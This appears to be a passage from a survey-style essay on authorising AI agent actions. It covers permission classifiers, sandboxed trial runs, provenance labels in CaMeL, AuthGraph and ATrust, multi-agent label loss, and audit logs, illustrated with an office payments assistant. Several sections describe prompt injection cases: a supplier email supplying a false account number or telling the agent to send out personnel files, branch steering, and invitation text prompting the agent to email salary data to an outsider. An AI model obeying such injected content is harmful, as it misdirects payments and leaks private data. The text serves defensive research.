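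The testers were probably less careful than they would be in ordinary work, because they were in a test environment, not on their own projects, and had little to lose. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, which favours a classifier whose known weakness is judging consent. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the study to explain why it was making the automatic mode the default. Its account of the study doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier wrongly refused safe commands, and a reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053.

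People seem to catch considerably more threats when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew it was a test. They caught about two thirds of the threats on average, but only about a fifth of players caught every threat while refusing no more than one in five safe commands. The game's commands and players differ from those in Anthropic's study, so the gap between 14% and 66% can't all be due to expectation, but the study is much closer to real work in how rarely threats appear.

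*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval requests show a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even an attentive person may be unable to judge it. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) judged a permission by its scope, the task and the environment, which a command alone often doesn't reveal. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Many of those rejections surely have nothing to do with safety, but people evidently do object when they can understand what the agent is proposing.

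Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones as involving serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. These sessions are closer to real work than the study, but people who choose manual approval may have different projects and habits, and flagged sessions aren't typical of all sessions.

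These findings are a reason for the office not to rely on a colleague clicking "approve" fifty times a day. They don't show that a colleague would do badly reviewing two large payments a week, each shown with the supplier's name and the invoice. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally.

### Commands that hide their effects

A classifier can judge an action's effect only if its inputs show that effect. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete old build files and rebuild a project, and the agent runs the project's own clean-up script. In one project the script removes only the build files, and in another it also removes the source code, but the request and the command are the same in both. An interpreter such as Python creates the same problem more generally, because the command may name a file of code without showing its contents. Anthropic's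 rule about considering what a program does works best when the agent has just written the program, because the code then appears in the tool calls. The code of a program that was already in the project may not appear there.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, which has no network access. It then runs the command in the environment and records which files changed, which connections the program attempted and what it printed. A language model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the results. If it refuses, Caper restores the saved copy.

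The tests of Caper used 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without the report, the approving model let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. When a model instead predicted the effects without running the command, harm got through in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, but the approving model still blocked 61.8% of the twins, apparently because a prediction left the effects uncertain.

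A program might behave differently after its trial run, and Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the system. Rollback also can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, such as a message to an outside service. Caper wouldn't help much with the office's payments, because it can't try a bank transfer and then roll it back unless the bank offers a test mode. But a payment's effect is usually explicit in the call, so a check like ScopeGate works well there.

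### The same call to different destinations

Sometimes a reviewer can't judge even a clear call without knowing more about its destination. Sending a project's code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may leak confidential work, and the two commands can look the same. Before the action runs, the software checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, and Anthropic's classifier now receives that information. The same problem arises when the assistant emails the month's figures, because a reviewer can't tell from an unfamiliar address whether it belongs to the office's accountant or to a stranger.

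This information comes from outside the call, so someone has to supply it and keep it current. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts the folder the agent is working in and the repositories connected to it when the session starts. Administrators can add others, but if they add too few, the classifier blocks ordinary work, and if they add a whole service where anyone can open an account, it may trust strangers too. A destination can also change after the check, for example when someone makes a private repository public.

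### Actions that nobody checks

A check's error rate covers only the actions it reviews. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code's automatic mode had a far higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks than in Anthropic's own tests, partly because the classifier did not check many of the actions.

Exemptions are hard to avoid, since reviewing everything takes time and money. OpenAI's reviewer for its coding agent Codex examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without approval. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused 7. This division makes sense if nothing inside the sandbox needs protecting from the agent, which isn't true when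 the sandbox contains the only copy of someone's work.

Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege has to apply at several levels: which tools an agent has, whether the current step needs them, what arguments the agent passes, how much data it gets back and what it delegates. A strict check at one level can leave another unprotected. The office might check every call to its payments tool but forget that its bookkeeping tool can change a supplier's bank details. If the list of approved accounts takes its numbers from the bookkeeping records, an unchecked edit there would let a payment to the wrong account pass the payments check.

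The default setting determines how the office discovers such an omission. If the check blocks unlisted tools, the bookkeeping tool stops working and someone asks why. If the check lets them run, the office may find out only when a supplier complains that it hasn't been paid.

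## Tracking where a request came from

A check like ScopeGate compares a payment's account number with a list, regardless of how the number got into the call. A colleague may have typed it, the assistant may have found it in the office's records, or a supplier may have sent it by email. A review can base its verdict on whose data and instructions led to the call, as well as on who makes the request and what the action does.

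Siu and colleagues break this into two pieces of information: which of the agent's inputs served as instructions for the action, and where those inputs came from. In one of their examples, a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains text naming a payment method. Placing the order serves the user's task, so a check based only on the task would allow it. But the payment method would then come from the website, when only the user should choose it.

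Their combined definition of a secure action doesn't rule this case out. It allows instructions from an outside source whenever the action serves the user's task, but it also requires every action to serve that task, so the condition about sources excludes nothing more. To protect the user, a rule has to apply to individual arguments, such as the payment method or the account to pay, as well as to the action as a whole.

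### Who gave authority and where content came from

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two separate graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. In the accounts office, it might run from a colleague to the assistant, then to the finance subagent and the payments service. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. It might run from a supplier to the inbox, then to the assistant, and then into a payment's account number.

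The inbox belongs in both graphs because the assistant needs permission to read it and because it supplies text that anyone outside the office may have written. The tool call is also in both graphs, and reviewing it requires both.

| Who asks for the payment | Source of the account number | Delegation graph | Provenance graph | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague | office's supplier records | may pay | trusted | allow |
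| Ana | office's supplier records | may not pay | trusted | refuse |
| A colleague | supplier's email | may pay | untrusted | refuse, or ask the colleague |

A review that used only the delegation graph would approve the payment to the emailed account because the colleague may make payments, while one that used only the provenance graph would approve Ana's payment because the account number came from a reliable place. Delegation tokens can carry much of the delegation graph. Rajani and colleagues proved in 2016 that tracking all influence stops confused deputy attacks in a small programming language, but the provenance graph is harder to build for a language model.

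### A payment through CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, tracks provenance by keeping untrusted content away from the planning model. It builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and acts while a second model, without tools, reads the untrusted content. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that this separation isn't enough, because an attacker can still alter the data passed to a correctly chosen tool call. CaMeL therefore also labels every value.

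Suppose Ana asks the assistant to pay the latest invoice from the stationery supplier, and the invoice is in an email:

1. The planning model receives Ana's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it as a variable, so the planning model never reads it.
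3. The program passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns an amount and an account number.
4. The interpreter labels both values with their source, the supplier's email, and with the parties who may read them.
5. Before it calls the payments tool, the interpreter runs the office's policy for that tool. The policy is a small function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or refuses the call.

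If the email also contains an instruction to send out the personnel files, the plan doesn't change, because the program has no step for sending them and the quarantined model can't add one. At most, the model can return a wrong value.

Labels follow values as the program combines them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalises a CaMeL label as a pair (S, R), where S is the set of sources that influenced the value and R is the set of parties that may read it. Combining two values gives

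(S₁ ∪ S₂, R₁ ∩ R₂).

When a program combines two values, the result carries the sources of both, and only parties allowed to read both values may read it. For example, if the program puts a supplier's invoice number and a customer's name into one message, the message counts as partly written by the supplier, and only people allowed to see the customer's name can receive it.

One payment policy in Nikolaou and colleagues is

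send money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted),

where "tainted" means that the value came from an untrusted source. Under this rule, the interpreter refuses Ana's payment because the supplier's email provided the account number.

The refusal is right, but it depends on where the account number and amount came from, not on Ana's lack of permission. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so the same rule would have let her payment through if the program had taken both values from the office's own records. The host would have to check separately whether she is allowed to make the payment.

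The rule would also block the same request from a colleague who is allowed to pay. The office could have the program take the account number from its supplier records, but the amount would still come from the email. The office could then ask the colleague to confirm the amount, or write a looser rule that allows emailed amounts below a ceiling.

CaMeL also lets untrusted data choose between steps that are already in the plan. If the program pays overdue invoices today and the rest on Friday, a supplier can get paid sooner by marking an invoice as overdue. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a breach of the plan. Branch steering seems acceptable when it only changes a payment date, but it would be a problem if one of the branches skipped an approval.

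### Security, completed tasks and cost

In early tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while still completing many tasks, according to Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *AgentDyn*. But they found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after it starts, and they built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all do, for example because a checkout page requires the user to log in first. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, compare several defences on both benchmarks, with the following results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

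| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attacks | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attacks | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 47% | 53% | 38% |
| CaMeL | 34% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | 76% | 1% | 51% | 2% |
| ATrust | 79% | 1% | 63% | 4% |

CaMeL completes no tasks on AgentDyn because its planning model must write the whole program before the agent has read anything, so it can't plan for a login request on a page it hasn't seen.

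It is less certain how much CaMeL lowers task completion on more predictable tasks. With GPT-4o mini, Zhang and Lu report that CaMeL completed 32% of AgentDojo's tasks, while Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, report 48%. Setup matters a great deal because the program has to handle each tool's output, and the planning model knows the output's format only from the tool's description. Peters-Gill and colleagues added those formats to the descriptions and tested five models on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models therefore seem to reduce this loss, though even a perfect planner couldn't write the AgentDyn programs in advance.

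The security CaMeL adds is also becoming harder to measure. In the same study, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks from an extended version of AgentDojo without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general immunity, because adaptive attackers have succeeded against every leading model in a large test. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) found that CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in one part of AgentDojo even with its label policies turned off. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner was enough to stop those attacks, so this test did not measure what the label checks add.

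The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) covers several other systems that try to stop untrusted data from influencing privileged tool calls without authorisation. The newer ones mostly try to recover the flexibility that CaMeL gives up. For example, *Language-Based Agent Control* lets a subagent keep using tools after it has read untrusted data, but labels then restrict which calls the subagent can make.

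AuthGraph, the system from Wang and colleagues, lets the agent read everything and checks its actions against a separate specification. A planner writes the specification using only the user's request and the list of tools. For each security-critical argument, the specification lists the tools whose output may supply the value. If a user asks for a flight and a hotel, the flight code may come only from the flight search, so AuthGraph blocks a code that came from a hotel listing. The planner can extend the specification when a task turns out to need more steps.

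Whether AuthGraph protects the office's payments depends on which source the specification names. If account numbers may come only from the supplier records, AuthGraph should block the emailed one. If a colleague has asked the assistant to pay "the invoice in this email", the specification may well name the email, and a false account number in it would match the specification. Wang and colleagues say AuthGraph is not meant to stop attacks on the authoritative source itself.

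ATrust uses a small, specially trained model to divide each tool's output into pieces and keep only those relevant to the task. The agent can then follow a login request without following an unrelated instruction on the same page. In Zhang and Lu's tests, ATrust used 9–16% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than no defence. They don't give a comparable figure for CaMeL.

But ATrust depends on a model's judgement, so it lacks CaMeL's guarantee that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan. When Zhang and Lu adapted their attacks to ATrust, the success rate on AgentDyn rose from 3.6% to between 8% and 12%, compared with 50% for the same agent without a defence. Relevance is also a poor test for the supplier's email, because a false account number is just as relevant to paying an invoice as a true one.

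### Labels lost between agents

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. One agent may include untrusted data in its instruction to another. The second agent treats the whole instruction as its user's request, so the data loses its label. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any system where one agent can call another and at least one tool returns untrusted data, provided the agents can carry out ordinary sequences of calls.

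The original version did not check the message between the agents. In the repaired version, an agent sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels. The receiving agent's planning model never reads the data, but the agent's program can use it. So when the office assistant delegates a payment, the finance subagent would receive the instruction to pay along with a labelled account number, and the payment policy could still block the payment.

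Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the repair. On the professional tasks, the repair lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

### Whether everything ends up untrusted

A common objection to labels is that they spread until every value counts as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and notes that it defeats the purpose of tracking labels.

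CaMeL limits the spread of taint by labelling individual variables instead of the whole conversation. Reading one supplier's email doesn't taint an account number that the program took from the office's records. But when the quarantined model summarises ten emails, the summary carries all ten labels, even if nine of the emails contributed nothing.

*Sightline* (2026) tries to remove such unnecessary labels by estimating which inputs actually influenced a model's output. It removed more of them than any of the seven methods it was compared with, although its lead over one was not statistically significant. A policy that blocked calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attack calls in the test. However, a wrong estimate could remove a label that was needed and let an attack through. Across the wider test, *Sightline* kept the labels of almost all the attack-related inputs.

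Another proposal would replace yes-or-no labels with graded ones that measure how much information a value carries about each source. This might work well for summaries, but less well for payments. An account number is only a few digits long, so a small amount of influence is enough to redirect the money.

A person can also endorse a value, which removes its untrusted label for a particular use. The colleague might approve an emailed account number after checking it against a signed contract. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work that combines endorsement with plans designed to avoid untrusted data, so that people receive fewer endorsement requests. As with the list of approved accounts, endorsement helps only if the colleague checks the value against a source that suppliers' emails can't alter.

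### Who writes the policies

Labels are useful only if a policy specifies which ones are acceptable for each call. CaMeL's policies are Python functions, which most of the office's staff couldn't write. The work of writing policies can also grow quickly with the number of tools. Li and colleagues found that Progent, which controls access to tools through written policies, completed far fewer tasks on AgentDyn because accurate policies are hard to set for a large number of tools.

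Users may not have to write a policy for each task, though. The office could have a programmer write one rule requiring the account number for every payment to come from the supplier records. Most of the difficulty is with unusual requests, where nobody has decided in advance which sources are acceptable.

A model can draft rules for those requests, as AuthGraph's planner does. Surapani and colleagues object that this is circular if the same model writes the policy and is restricted by it. AuthGraph avoids part of the problem because its planner never reads the emails or web pages an attacker might control, but the planner could still misread a vague request. Nikolaou and colleagues also use a model to turn plain-language requirements into formal rules. Ordinary software then rejects any rule that is malformed or names a tool that doesn't exist, but a rule that passes these checks may still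 be wrong.

Surapani and colleagues suggest letting the user approve or narrow a readable version of the proposed limits, or preparing templates for common tasks. Templates would suit the office well, since most of its payments follow a few patterns.

### When every step is permitted

A review that uses both graphs and a good policy for each tool can still miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. Suppose a company lets its managers ask an assistant for the total pay of any group of staff, but not for one person's pay. A manager asks for the total for a group of six, and later for the total for five of them. Both requests are permitted, but subtracting the second total from the first gives the sixth person's pay.

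The manager had authority to make each request, and no outsider supplied any of the content. The labels on both answers would correctly name the payroll records as their source. Surapani and colleagues explain that such methods can track which sources contributed to an output, but not what the output reveals.

Database researchers have studied this problem for decades and developed defences such as checking each query against earlier ones and adding small random errors to the answers. Surapani and colleagues doubt that these methods transfer directly to agents, because the methods assume a fixed set of data and statistical queries, whereas an agent combines changing information from many tools by reasoning in ordinary language. Assistants are also useful largely because they combine information, so a strict limit would block a lot of legitimate work.

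Checking a whole plan in advance helps with some combinations. Nikolaou and colleagues built a system that converts a CaMeL program into a model of every path it could take and checks each path against rules about the order of steps. The office could require a colleague's approval before any payment, for example. If a path breaks the rule, the planning model receives that path as an example and tries to repair the program before any tool runs. This also avoids spending money on a plan that would fail at its last step. The path model is deliberately conservative about loops, so the check may reject some safe programs.

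Such a check finds only the sequences that somebody thought to forbid. It also covers one plan at a time, so it could miss the manager asking for the two totals on different days.

### Seven requirements for agent authorisation

Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements from the failures they reviewed and rate how well ten families of mechanisms meet them. They present the list as a proposal and don't claim it is complete.

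| Requirement | What it would mean in the accounts office | Best rating for any one family |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | every payment traces back to a verified chain of parties | substantial |
| Explicit delegation | the assistant's authority for a task states the permitted actions, recipients and time | substantial |
| Attenuation | the subagent never has more authority than the assistant has for the task | complete |
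| Limits on combined effects | what the assistant learns and discloses across all its tools stays within the task | partial |
| Validity in time | authority ends when the task ends or someone cancels it | substantial |
| Enforcement at the call | a control outside the model can stop each call before it takes effect | complete |
| Audit | records resist tampering and identify the people responsible | substantial |

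Each mechanism is rated only within its own scope. Sandboxes are rated "complete" for enforcement because they control every access to the computer's files and network, but they can't check whether a payment fits the user's task. Two of the authors assigned the ratings, which cover only the literature they reviewed, so a suitable mechanism may exist elsewhere.

The limit on combined effects is the only requirement for which no family rates above "partial". Information-flow control (which includes CaMeL) and provenance tokens rate "partial", and the other eight families rate "none". The paper identifies no mechanism that calculates how much an agent has learned or disclosed in total and compares it with what the task needs. The three example systems it assesses also rate "none": an MCP server with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents and an imagined workflow between two organisations.

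The eight requirements in *Delegation Without Trust* don't include a limit on combined effects, so a system could meet all of them and still give the manager both totals.

### What an audit record needs

When a review can't prevent an indirect route, a good record at least lets someone reconstruct it afterwards. This is often impossible today. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their environments.

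Suppose the office discovers that a payment went to the wrong account. A log that names only the assistant would be almost useless. The office would need a record like this one:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Originator | a named colleague asked for the payment; the supplier's email provided the account number |
| Chain | colleague, assistant, finance subagent, payments service |
| Arguments | invoice number, €400, account to pay |
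| Rule applied | "allow payments under €1,000", in the version then in force |
| Verdict | allowed automatically, with the date and time |

The originator field needs the colleague's name to show whose authority the assistant used, and the email to show that the colleague didn't choose the account. The entry for the rule also has to identify its version, because someone may have changed the settings since then. In this case the record shows that the rule checked the amount but not the source of the account number, so a likely repair is to add a check of the source.

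The office has to record allowed calls as well as refused ones, because a successful indirect route appears as an allowed call. Surapani and colleagues would also log each tool's output, because it may have influenced later decisions. They note that PROV-DM, an existing web standard for recording provenance, can describe both graphs. It has one relation for a party acting on behalf of another and one for data derived from other data.

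An attacker who controls an agent might try to erase the evidence, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit its own log. Each record can also include a digest of the record before it, so that changing an entry later breaks its link to the next one. Digital signatures can show that a particular key was used to approve a handover, but not that the key's owner intended the payment that followed.

Records also help people whose requests the system refuses. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and text in an invitation leads it to propose emailing salary data to an outsider. On review, the system refuses because the user delegated only calendar reading and the proposal came from untrusted text. The user can then examine the record and confirm the refusal, narrow the request or approve it once.

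### Records and privacy

A complete record of this kind would contain a lot of private information, which might include medical or financial details about people who never used the assistant and don't know it exists. It would also attract thieves. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require organisations to keep personal data to a minimum, but Surapani and colleagues point out that the regulation doesn't specify how much of a delegation chain is enough to hold someone accountable.

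The office could log a reference to the supplier's email and a digest of its contents instead of copying the email itself. An investigator could then confirm which email the assistant had read, and the usual access rules would still protect the text. But if someone deleted the email, the digest would prove only that a particular text had once existed.

Surapani and colleagues also suggest encrypting sensitive fields, restricting who may read the log and for what purpose, and limiting how long the organisation keeps it. Researchers are exploring cryptographic proofs that show an authorised person approved an action without revealing that person's identity, but nobody has yet standardised a way to combine them across a long chain.

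Another option is to keep full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. The office might record the complete history of each payment but only the time and file name when the assistant reads an invoice. This would reduce the privacy risk and the cost of storage. But it could leave a gap in the records, because an indirect route to a payment may begin when the assistant reads an ordinary file.
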